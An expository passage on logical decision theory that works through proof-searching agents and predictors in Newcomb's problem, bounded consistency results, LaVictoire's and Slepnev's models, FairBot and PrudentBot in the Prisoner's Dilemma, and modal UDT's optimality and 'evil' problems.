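Suppose this predictor finds a proof of A()=1, but the agent halts and takes both boxes. Then T also has a proof of A()=2 that writes out the agent's run. If that proof has t symbols, the two proofs together give a proof of a contradiction with little more than N+t symbols, so the agent needs to assume Con(T, n) only for some n slightly above N+t. The limit of N symbols makes the other half of the equivalence harder to prove, because the predictor finds a proof of A()=1 only if one fits within that limit. If writing out the run takes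 more than N symbols, there must be a shorter proof in T of what the agent does.

If T is consistent, PA proves Con(T, n) for each particular n, however strong T is. The proof can go through every string of up to n symbols and verify that none is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out that the number of strings to check is exponential in n. Hardly any interesting proof is as short as 100 binary digits, and there are already about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary strings of up to that length.

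PA has much shorter proofs of bounded consistency when T is PA itself. Pudlák reports that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether a theory has proofs of its own bounded consistency whose length is polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n. Pudlák showed in the 1980s that many theories do, including PA and ZFC. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, for which PA can define truth, so PA can carry out ZFC's soundness argument for those formulas. The hard part is keeping the definitions and proofs short.

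Friedman also proved that, for some ε > 0, every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's and uses a sentence that means "I have no proof in T of n symbols or fewer". This sentence is true, so any proof of it in T has more than n symbols. The sentence has a short proof from Con(T, n), so Con(T, n) cannot have a very short proof either.

If S proves Con(T), it can prove Con(T, n) in about log n symbols by substituting n into the general statement. LaVictoire's log N arises in the same way. The gap between log n and n^ε also gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem, since a theory that proved its own consistency would have proofs shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

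Suppose that the agent and the predictor both use PA, and that the agent searches for a proof by reading all proofs of up to L symbols. Its run takes at least about 2^L steps, so writing the run out takes at least that many symbols, and the agent needs Con(PA, n) for some n above 2^L. By Friedman's bound, every proof of that sentence in PA has at least 2^(εL) symbols, which is more than L once L is large. The agent therefore cannot find the proof it needs, and raising L widens the gap. Replacing consistency by bounded consistency does not remove the difficulty for this agent, unless PA has a much shorter proof of what the agent does. An outside observer can still prove the sentence, since the observer's work does not lengthen the agent's run. An agent that uses PA+1 can also prove it, by substitution.

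### When the predictor's theory is stronger

PA also proves every true sentence Con(PA+1, n), but nobody knows whether it can do so with proofs of polynomial length. Pudlák conjectures that it cannot, and more generally that no theory S has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S+Con(S). Freund and Pakhomov explain that this is hard to settle because a proof of the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Chow shows that if similar conjectures are true, someone who trusts only a theory much weaker than PA can use a proof in that theory to rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself.

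Unprovability alone does not make the bounded statements hard to prove. Freund and Pakhomov consider PA with an added axiom called slow consistency. The axiom states that, for every number x at which a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value, the part of PA with induction for formulas up to complexity x is consistent. PA does not prove the axiom, or that the function always has a value, but it has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of the enlarged theory. The method does not extend to PA+1.

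In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, Monroe (2026) asks for which axioms φ a theory S has short proofs of the bounded consistency of S+φ. Monroe shows that if S has polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency, and a very weak theory of arithmetic proves Con(S) → Con(S+φ), then S also has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S+φ, n), the statement that S+φ has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. The theorem does not require φ to be true, so it covers PA+¬Con(PA), whose consistency provably follows from that of PA. PA therefore has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of this unsound theory.

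Monroe conjectured that, for a large class of theories, the proofs are short only if a somewhat stronger theory, elementary arithmetic, proves Con(S) → Con(S+φ). Monroe later refuted this using a sentence, constructed by Pavel Hrubeš, for which the proofs are short even though no such implication is provable. Pudlák's conjecture remains open.

Even if the individual proofs exist, an agent may be unable to prove that they always will. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, shows that PA+1 does not prove the general statement "for every n, PA proves Con(PA+1, n)". Suppose it did, and reason in PA+1:

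1. If PA+1 contains a contradiction of n symbols, PA can check it, so PA proves that Con(PA+1, n) is false.
2. By the general statement, PA also proves Con(PA+1, n), so PA is inconsistent.
3. This contradicts the axiom Con(PA), so PA+1 is consistent.

PA+1 would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent. Bounded consistency is different. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a weak theory of arithmetic can prove, for suitable T, that T proves its own bounded consistency statement Con(T, n) for every n. But T cannot derive "each of these sentences is true" from "T proves each of these sentences", because that step is again reflection.

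### Matching the assumption to the agent

The table lists the conditions that make each half of the equivalence true. To rely on the prediction, the agent must be able to prove these conditions in S. T contains PA throughout, and t is the length of the proof in T that writes out the agent's run.

| Agent | Predictor | So that T does not predict one-boxing falsely | So that the predictor finds a proof when the agent takes one box |
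|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program that halts | Reads all proofs in T | T is consistent | Nothing more |
| Ordinary program that may run forever | Reads all proofs in T | T is 1-consistent | Nothing more |
| Program with a halting oracle that always chooses | Reads all proofs in T | T is 1-consistent | T proves enough about which searches fail to derive the choice |
| Ordinary program that halts | Reads proofs of up to N symbols | T has no contradiction of up to about N+t symbols | Some proof of A()=1 fits into N symbols |

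## What the agent does when it can prove the predictor sound, and when it cannot

In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power seems to make an agent poorer. The predictor is too weak to run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the predictor in full, so it can work out before choosing whether the opaque box is full. The prediction then has probability 1 whichever action the agent considers, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque one empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, so the agent takes both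 and gets $1,000.

A less powerful agent, or one that ignored its own simulation, might have got the million. The puzzle became known as "agent simulates predictor". Drescher distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, had discussed with others. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a similar game from Soares and Fallenstein. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the opponent foresees this and does best by writing 1.

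Drescher's problem does not contradict itself. Some readers thought it did, because the prediction seems to depend on the agent's choice when we work out what the predictor does, but not when we work out what the agent does. The predictor reasons about the agent's program, so a different program could have led to a different prediction. But this program computes the prediction first and then treats it as fixed, much as if both boxes were transparent.

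### Slepnev's formal version

Slepnev published a formal model of the puzzle in May 2011. It uses the type of agent described in Slepnev's earlier *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent searches all proofs up to some length M for statements of the form "if A()=a, then U()=u", and takes the action with the highest u it has found. The predictor searches only proofs up to a much smaller length N, but it has an axiom the agent lacks, that the agent's theory is consistent.

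Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor can reason as follows.

1. The agent searches far enough to find a proof that the box holds X, because it has room to write out the predictor's whole run.
2. It therefore finds proofs that taking one box pays X and that taking both pays X + 1,000.
3. If it takes one box all the same, it must also have found a proof that doing so pays at least X + 1,000.
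4. The agent's theory can check the agent's finished run, so it would also prove A()=1. It would then prove that U returns two different numbers.
5. That would make the agent's theory inconsistent, which the predictor's extra axiom rules out. So the agent takes both boxes.

This argument is short because it works for any X and does not require the predictor to run the agent. The predictor finds it within N symbols and leaves the box empty. The agent's proof that the box is empty is much longer because it writes out the predictor's run, which takes on the order of 2^N symbols, so M has to be larger than that.

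One objection to the model is that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair advantage. The agent cannot have a matching axiom about the predictor, because two consistent theories cannot prove each other consistent. Without the axiom, the predictor could not prove what the agent does, and the model would need a rule for that case. If the rule is to leave the box empty, removing the axiom gains the agent nothing, because it still simulates the predictor, finds the box empty, and takes both boxes.

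An agent that settled on one box after a short search might do better, since a predictor with limited resources could then follow its reasoning. Slepnev's agent may be able to prove that relying on long proofs costs it the million. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would act on such a proof, but this agent has no rule for doing so. It searches for proofs up to length M and uses whatever it finds.

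### LaVictoire's agent

In 2015 LaVictoire built two games in which one program has the stronger axioms and the other can search further. In both, the predictor goes through proofs in its theory T until it finds a proof of A()=1 or A()=2. It fills the opaque box in the first case and leaves it empty in the second. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty. The agent looks for the best payoff first:

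```
A():
    for u = 1001000, then 1000000, then 1000, then 0:
        look for a proof in S of
            "if A()=1, then U()=u" or "if A()=2, then U()=u"
        if there is one, take the action in the first one found, and stop
    take both boxes
```

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has a separate chicken rule. LaVictoire's agent does not need one, because its search for $1,001,000 has the same effect. Suppose S proves A()≠1. Then S also proves "if A()=1, then U()=1,001,000", because S proves any conditional whose first half it refutes. The agent finds a proof of this type in its first search and immediately takes an action. So it cannot choose one action in the usual way after proving that it will not take the other.

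### An agent that trusts its predictor

In the game that LaVictoire calls "agent trusts predictor", the agent searches proofs in ZFC of up to N symbols, and the predictor searches all proofs in PA. LaVictoire's lemma supplies a short proof in ZFC that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. From this and the code of U, ZFC derives the two payoffs that the agent needs:

- If A()=1, then PA proves A()=1, the box is full, and U()=1,000,000.
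- If A()=2, then PA does not prove A()=1, the box is empty, and U()=1,000.

These proofs have about log N symbols, plus a fixed number for the general argument, so both fit within the limit if N is large enough. We still have to show that the agent does not act on some other proof first.

Suppose the agent's first search finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and the agent then takes both. ZFC can check this finished run, so it proves A()=2, and therefore U()=1,001,000. But ZFC also proves that U()=1,000 if A()=2, so ZFC is inconsistent. A proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 would lead to a contradiction in the same way, because ZFC proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. So if ZFC is consistent, the first search finds nothing.

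The agent then searches for a proof that an action pays $1,000,000. Acting on a proof that two-boxing pays this amount would again produce a contradiction, but there is a proof that one-boxing does. The agent acts on that proof and takes one box, so it never reaches the searches for $1,000 and $0.

| Payoff sought | Does the agent act on a proof for one box? | Does it act on a proof for both boxes? |
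|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | No | No |
| $1,000,000 | Yes, and it stops here | No |
| $1,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| $0 | Not reached | Not reached |

The agent's run is finite, so it can be written out as a proof in PA that A()=1. The predictor eventually finds a proof of this and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The output of any program that halts is provable in PA, so the predictor's search is sure to end and it needs no halting oracle.

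The agent's theory proves that the prediction is accurate, but the agent cannot find out what the prediction is before it chooses. ZFC proves that the box is full, and two-boxing with a full box pays $1,001,000. But the obvious proof writes out the agent's run and is far too long for the agent to find. A much shorter proof cannot exist. If ZFC could prove that the box is full in slightly fewer than N symbols, a few more lines would show that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent would find this in its first search, and we have just seen that its first search finds nothing. Raising N does not help, because the same argument applies at the new limit.

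### The same game with the theories swapped

In LaVictoire's version of "agent simulates predictor", the predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols. The agent searches all PA proofs, with a halting oracle to report when a search would find nothing. Because the predictor's run is finite, a proof in PA can trace it step by step and establish whether the box is full. The agent can find this proof because its search has no length limit.

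Suppose first that the box is full. PA proves this, and therefore that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so the agent's first search succeeds. To take one box instead, the agent would have to find a proof in that search that one-boxing pays $1,001,000. It would then take one box and get $1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so the agent takes both boxes.

If the box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that one-boxing pays $0. If the agent acted on a proof from either of its first two searches, PA would have proved that its action pays $1,000,000 or more, which is false when the box is empty. So the agent goes on to search for a proof that an action pays $1,000, and finds one for two-boxing. It cannot act on a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000, because that would also be false if it took one box, so it takes both boxes.

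The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the predictor does. ZFC can carry out this argument because it proves that PA is sound. The proof mentions N only as a numeral, so it is short, and the predictor finds it when N is large enough. If ZFC is consistent, the predictor can't find a proof of A()=1 first, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

The next table shows which conditionals PA proves once the box is empty.

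| Payoff u | Does PA prove "if A()=1, then U()=u"? | Does PA prove "if A()=2, then U()=u"? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | No | No |
| $1,000,000 | No | No |
| $1,000 | No | Yes, and the agent acts on it |
| $0 | Yes | No |

PA does not prove any of the other six statements because, if it did, it could combine that statement with the provable payoff for the same action to prove A()≠1 or A()≠2. The agent's first search would then succeed, and the agent would act on a false theorem of PA.

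### Why it proves that one-boxing yields nothing

In LaVictoire's game, PA's proof of "if A()=1, then U()=0" follows the steps of the predictor's search to show that the box is empty, then uses the code of U to show that an empty box pays $0. The conditional can look like the spurious counterfactual that made an agent choose $5 over $10, but in that case the agent's theory also proved that the agent would take the $5. Here PA does not prove that the agent will take both boxes.

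The agent thus has exactly one provable payoff for each action, as the chicken rule is supposed to ensure. For one-boxing, PA proves a payoff of $0 and does not prove $1,000,000. A theory that proved both would refute the premise that the agent one-boxes, and one that proved neither would give the agent no way to evaluate the action.

The predictor's proof of A()=2 is finite, so the agent's theory, PA, can check it and therefore proves that ZFC proves A()=2. An observer who trusts ZFC can conclude that the agent will take both boxes. PA cannot draw this conclusion because it does not prove the required instance of reflection for ZFC, "if ZFC proves A()=2, then A()=2".

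For the same reason, PA cannot prove that the prediction is accurate. It has already proved that the prediction is two-boxing, so proving the prediction accurate would mean proving that the agent takes both boxes. In the trusting game, the agent's theory could prove the prediction accurate because it had no short proof of what the prediction would be.

PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent either, and in Slepnev's model the agent's theory likewise cannot prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. One possible explanation for why the agent takes both boxes is that it cannot rule out that the predictor reasons from contradictory axioms. A later version of the two games, with stronger oracles, can be used to test this explanation.

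### Replacing proof lengths with oracles

In *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, LaVictoire works out an idea of Jessica Taylor's that removes the limit on proof length from both programs. In the most realistic form of these games, both programs search a bounded number of proofs, but one has a much higher bound. In the 2015 games described above, one program runs a bounded search and the other has a halting oracle. In Taylor's version, one program has a halting oracle and the other has a second-level oracle, which answers in one step whether a program that itself uses a halting oracle will ever halt. This version is the least realistic of the three, but it doesn't require counting symbols.

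The theory that goes with the second-level oracle is PA+Π1, whose axioms are those of PA plus every true universal sentence. Π1 is the logicians' symbol for universal sentences. (PA+1 is a different theory, which adds only Con(PA) to PA.) For example, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is a universal sentence, because a computer can test each even number in turn. If the conjecture is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π1.

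No ordinary program can list these axioms, but a program with a halting oracle can. For each universal sentence, it uses the oracle to check whether a search for a counterexample would ever end, and accepts the sentence if the search would run forever. The program can then go through all proofs from the axioms it has accepted. Deciding whether it will ever find a proof of a particular sentence requires a second-level oracle, because the program itself uses a halting oracle.

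LaVictoire proves a counterpart of the earlier lemma for sentences that combine universal sentences using "and", "or" and "not". For any such sentence φ, ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ. ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, since all its axioms are true of the natural numbers, so φ is true if PA+Π1 proves it. For the converse, φ is equivalent to a list of alternatives, each of which states that certain universal sentences are true and certain others false. If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. The true universal sentences in that alternative are axioms of PA+Π1, and each false one has a counterexample that PA can check. PA+Π1 therefore proves the alternative, which implies φ.

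LaVictoire adds that a theory weaker than ZFC, PA with uniform reflection for PA, could fill the same role if it also proves PA+Π1 sound. The following argument shows that it does. A proof of φ in PA+Π1 uses only finitely many true universal sentences. Let π be their conjunction. Then PA proves π → φ, so π → φ is true by reflection. Since π is true, φ is also true. The argument needs uniform reflection because π can be any true universal sentence.

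### The two games with second-level oracles

When the agent trusts the predictor, it uses ZFC with a halting oracle, and the predictor uses PA+Π1 with a second-level oracle. The agent's choice depends only on which conditionals ZFC proves. "ZFC does not prove this conditional" is a universal sentence because it means no number codes a proof. A()=1 is therefore the kind of combination the lemma covers, and ZFC proves that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box. The rest of the argument is the same as before, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

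LaVictoire assumes for this step that ZFC is consistent. As with Slepnev's agent, this assumption is slightly too weak if the agent asks its oracle about the two actions one after the other, starting with one-boxing. Assuming that ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent is enough.

With the theories swapped, the agent uses PA+Π1 with a second-level oracle, and the predictor uses ZFC with a halting oracle. The predictor fills the box if ZFC proves A()=1. If such a proof exists, PA proves that it exists. If not, "no number codes a proof of A()=1 in ZFC" is a true universal sentence, and so an axiom of PA+Π1. The agent's theory therefore proves either that the box is full or that it is empty, and by the argument from the finite game, the agent takes both boxes. ZFC proves PA+Π1 sound, so it can carry out the same argument. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

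### Knowing that the predictor's theory is consistent does not help

A computer can check whether a given number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, so Con(ZFC) is a universal sentence. If ZFC is consistent, Con(ZFC) is true and therefore an axiom of PA+Π1. The agent in the swapped game then has a one-line proof that its predictor's theory is consistent, but it still takes both boxes. So the lack of a consistency proof cannot explain every case of two-boxing in these games.

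PA+Π1 proves far more about ZFC than its consistency. Consider the reflection principle for ZFC, "if ZFC proves φ, then φ", one sentence φ at a time:

- If ZFC does not prove φ, then PA+Π1 has "ZFC does not prove φ" as an axiom, and the conditional follows.
- If ZFC proves φ and φ is universal, then φ is true, because a consistent theory proves no false universal sentence. So φ is itself an axiom of PA+Π1.
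- If ZFC proves φ and φ is existential, then PA proves φ by checking an example, provided that ZFC is 1-consistent.

The conditional is unprovable only when ZFC proves φ and PA+Π1 does not, which requires a φ more complex than these. A()=2 is such a sentence because it concerns what PA+Π1 proves. "PA+Π1 proves φ" means that φ follows in PA from some list of universal sentences, every one true. That statement combines a "some" with an "every", so it lies one level above the sentences that PA+Π1 settles automatically.

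PA+Π1 proves that ZFC proves A()=2, because it can check the proof, but it does not prove A()=2 itself. If it did, it would refute one-boxing, the agent's first search would succeed, and the agent would act on a false theorem, which is impossible because PA+Π1 is sound. So the agent cannot prove that ZFC is sound for this sentence about its own choice. The general property that would guarantee a correct prediction here is 2-consistency, because the agent's oracle is one level higher than the one for which 1-consistency was enough.

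We might try to repair the agent by adding the missing conditional, "if ZFC proves A()=2, then A()=2", as an axiom. This changes the agent's program, so A now refers to the new agent. We assume that ZFC is sound, so the new axiom is true. If ZFC still proved A()=2, the new agent's theory would prove it too, and the agent would again act on a false theorem in its first search. So ZFC no longer proves A()=2. It does not prove A()=1 either, because the new agent still works out the prediction and takes both boxes. The predictor finds no proof of either action, so it can no longer predict the agent. It leaves the box empty by default, and the agent again gets $1,000.

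The repair fails because the agent takes both boxes in any sound theory S where it can find a proof of whether the box is full, whatever else S proves about the predictor. Given that proof, each action's payoff follows from the contents of the box, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The agent cannot act on a proof that an action has a different payoff, because taking the action would make the proved statement false, and S is sound. To get the million, the agent must be able to prove that the prediction matches its choice without first being able to prove what the prediction was. In the trusting games, it cannot first prove what the prediction was because the prediction depends on a computation beyond its reach.

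### Why the two theories can prove each other consistent

ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, and therefore consistent. If ZFC is consistent, PA+Π1 proves Con(ZFC), so each theory proves the other's consistency. The theorem on mutual consistency proofs doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to theories whose axioms a computer can list, and no computer can list the axioms of PA+Π1. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, and a program that listed the true universal sentences would solve it. To find out whether another program halts, one could run it while watching the list for the sentence "this program never halts". Eventually either the program would stop or the sentence would appear.

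The proof of the theorem fails at its first step, which takes a proof of Con(T) in S and relies on T being able to verify it. Here S is PA+Π1, T is ZFC, and the proof of Con(ZFC) is a single axiom. To verify that proof, ZFC would have to prove that Con(ZFC) is an axiom of PA+Π1. But Con(ZFC) is an axiom only if it is true, so ZFC would have to prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

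With the roles reversed, the second step fails instead. That step relied on one theory being able to verify any contradiction in the other. A contradiction in PA+Π1 would use finitely many true universal sentences as axioms. ZFC could verify each inference in the derivation, but it might be unable to prove that those sentences are true, and therefore that they are axioms of PA+Π1.

Without an oracle, an agent can have Con(ZFC) only if someone adds it to the agent's theory as an axiom, as in PA+Con(ZFC). ZFC cannot prove that theory consistent, since ZFC would then prove Con(ZFC) as well. The predictor's argument that the agent takes both boxes relied on the soundness of the agent's theory, so a predictor that uses ZFC can no longer complete that argument.

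## Adding consistency axioms to the agent or the predictor

If an agent's theory cannot prove Con(T), the simplest repair is to add Con(T) as an axiom. This works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code, a setting they describe as analogous to Newcomb's problem.

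### FairBot

Earlier writers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two such programs defect against each other if their code differs in any detail. Barasz and colleagues search for a proof instead of comparing code. Their program FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

Suppose two differently written FairBots meet. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

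1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

The two FairBots can even use theories that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA+¬Con(PA), because the argument uses only their shared part, PA. A FairBot with a sound theory never cooperates with a defector, but one with an unsound theory can. Consider an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. This opponent defects, but PA+¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates, so a FairBot with that theory cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

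### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect without losing CooperateBot's cooperation. PrudentBot avoids this waste. It cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

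PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA is consistent and so does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. To predict this, another program must prove that PrudentBot's search for such a proof fails. PA cannot prove this, since it would then also prove Con(PA). PA+1 can, because it has Con(PA) as an axiom and also proves that PA proves that DefectBot defects. Together, these imply that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates.

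Against FairBot, the steps are as follows.

1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. PA+1 proves this, so FairBot passes the test in PA+1.
2. PA can check that finite proof, so PA proves that FairBot passes this test.
3. It follows in PA that PrudentBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that PrudentBot does.
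4. By the argument for two FairBots, both cooperate.

PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. A weakened PrudentBot that used PA for both tests would defect against FairBot and against itself. To cooperate, it would need a PA proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For both opponents, that statement is equivalent in PA to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

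| Opponent | Does PA prove that it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Does PA+1 prove that it defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's action | First theory among PA, PA+1 and PA+2 that proves this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defects | PA+1 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates | PA |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates | PA |
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defects | PA+2 |

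The last row needs PA+2 because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot only after a search in PA+1 has failed, and proving that failure requires Con(PA+1).

### Decision problems in provability logic

To find out how far this repair extends, we need a precise class of decision problems. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate programs that use a halting oracle to search for proofs into formulas with □. In one example, the world pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, the payoff is 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the payoff is 10". The two programs then become two equivalences:

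- u ↔ a
- a ↔ □(a → u)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the agent takes action 1. In the agent's formula, u occurs only inside □, because the agent can prove things about the world but cannot run it. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that equations of this form have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

A modal decision problem consists of a finite list of actions, a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst, and a formula for each outcome that gives the conditions under which it occurs. The formulas may contain □, the usual logical connectives and a letter for each action. PA must prove that exactly one outcome occurs.

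The agent for these problems, modal UDT, searches like LaVictoire's agent. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in order, looking for a proof that the action leads to the outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

A problem is fair, or extensional, if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor runs the agent's code, but not if the predictor fills the box only when PA proves A()=1. In the second case, a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, while the earlier program that takes one box unless PA proves 0 = 1 gets nothing.

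### Enough consistency settles every closed sentence

An agent whose theory is too weak can fail even on a fair problem. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent, action 2 pays $10 if PA is inconsistent, and each pays nothing otherwise. PA is consistent, so the agent should take action 1, but modal UDT with PA as its theory takes action 2.

- If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first search would succeed and it would take action 1. PA can prove this conditional. So PA proves that taking action 2 implies Con(PA), and therefore that action 2 pays nothing.
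- PA does not prove that action 1 pays $10. If it did, it would also prove Con(PA), because inconsistency would lead the agent to take action 1 and get nothing.
- PA does not prove that action 2 pays $10 or that action 1 pays nothing. The agent would act on such a proof and make a theorem of PA false.
- The proof that action 2 pays nothing is therefore the only one the agent finds, and it acts on it.

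With PA+1, the agent proves in its first search that action 1 pays $10, and takes it.

This example generalizes because the outcome of each action in a fair problem depends only on closed sentences, which are built from 0 = 1, □ and the logical connectives, with no letters for actions. We can evaluate a closed sentence at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence 0 = 1 is false at every level, and □φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, as if PA were inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on.

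PA+n proves a closed sentence exactly when it is true at every level from n upwards. As the levels rise, □φ can change from true to false, but never back. So if a sentence contains k different parts that begin with □, its truth value stops changing by level k, and PA+k either proves or refutes it. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses a closely related fact, that a modal agent's behaviour is eventually constant along these levels. A modal agent, such as FairBot, PrudentBot or modal UDT, acts only on the basis of which statements are provable. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* has an accompanying computer program that works out how such agents play against each other.

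### The optimality result

For every fair modal decision problem, there is a number n such that modal UDT with PA+n gets the best outcome that any agent can get. Any larger n also works. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose n large enough for PA+n to settle which outcome each action produces.
2. Let i be the first action that produces the best achievable outcome. Because the problem is fair, PA+n proves that if the agent takes action i, it gets that outcome.
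3. The agent cannot stop earlier at a proof that some action produces a better outcome. It would take that action, and since PA+n is sound, it would get an outcome that no agent can get.
4. So the agent either reaches the proof about action i or stops at another action with an equally good outcome.

In the original version of the result, the agent had a special axiom for each problem, stating which outcome each action produces. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger claim that Paul Christiano suggested. On any fair problem, the agent does at least as well as any rival modal agent, provided the agent's theory is sound and proves which action the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets. Because the problem is fair, the theory also proves that the rival's action would give the agent the same outcome. The agent finds this proof unless it has already found a proof that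 some action gives an outcome at least as good.

Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace all the special axioms, because the rival's action and its outcome are both closed sentences. George Boolos had already published the theorem that such sentences can be proved or disproved with a strong enough consistency axiom. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

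### Evil problems

The optimality result allows n to depend on the problem. No single agent can be optimal on every fair problem, because for any agent we can construct an "evil" problem that it fails. The LessWrong user drnickbone described the idea informally, and others later turned it into formulas with □. The evil problem for an agent pays $5 for the action that agent would take in this same problem and $10 for any other action. The payment depends only on the action taken, so the problem is fair, but the targeted agent always gets $5.

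Suppose the target is modal UDT with PA, choosing between actions 1 and 2. PA proves that the target gets $5, so if PA proved that one of the target's actions pays $10, it would also prove that the target does not take that action. But the target would take the action on finding the $10 proof, which would make the theorem false. The target therefore finds no proof of a $10 payoff, then finds the proof that action 1 pays $5 and takes action 1. A program that always takes action 2 gets $10.

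Modal UDT with PA+2 also gets $10, because PA+2 proves that the target takes action 1. PA+1 can prove that the search for "action 1 pays $10" fails, but not that the search for "action 2 pays $10" fails. The target reaches the second search only after the first has failed, and PA cannot prove that the first fails. For the same reason, Slepnev's chicken rule depended on more than the consistency of S. But for every n, including n = 2, the agent with PA+n has its own evil problem.

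An evil problem can seem too contrived to count against an agent. A rival can do better than the target only if it always takes one action that happens to be right, or if it works out what the target does, which requires a stronger theory than the target has. If someone added the answer to the target's program as an axiom, the changed program would get $10. It would no longer be the program the problem was built for, but someone could build a new evil problem for it.

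### When the predictor works by proof

The optimality result does not cover problems that depend on what a predictor can prove about the agent. For example, in two problems with the same two actions, the agent wins the first if PA+n proves that it takes action 1, and wins the second if PA+n proves that it takes action 2. For each problem, some program with a fixed action wins, but no modal agent wins both.

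1. If PA+n is inconsistent, PA can check the contradiction. PA then proves that both predictors' searches succeed, and hence that both problems pay.
2. In that case, all the agent's searches have the same results in both problems, so it takes the same action in both. PA can prove this with the help of Löb's theorem.
3. Suppose PA+n proves that the agent takes action 1 in one problem and action 2 in the other. PA+n then proves that PA+n is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

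A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that one agent can win both problems if the predictors use PA+1 or a stronger theory. This is not possible, because the argument above works for every n.

Newcomb's problem has a similar difficulty when the agent's searches have no length limit. Suppose the predictor uses PA, and LaVictoire's agent uses PA+1 and a halting oracle. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, which is the assumption that was missing. We can work out what happens level by level, starting from 0. The box is full at a level if the agent takes one box at all lower levels. A sentence counts as provable in PA+1 at a level if it is true at all lower levels except 0.

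| Level | Opaque box | Conditional on which the agent acts | Agent's action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | "If A()=1, then U()=1,001,000" | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Full | "If A()=1, then U()=1,001,000" | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | Full | "If A()=2, then U()=1,001,000" | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| 3 | Empty | "If A()=2, then U()=1,001,000" | Both boxes | $1,000 |
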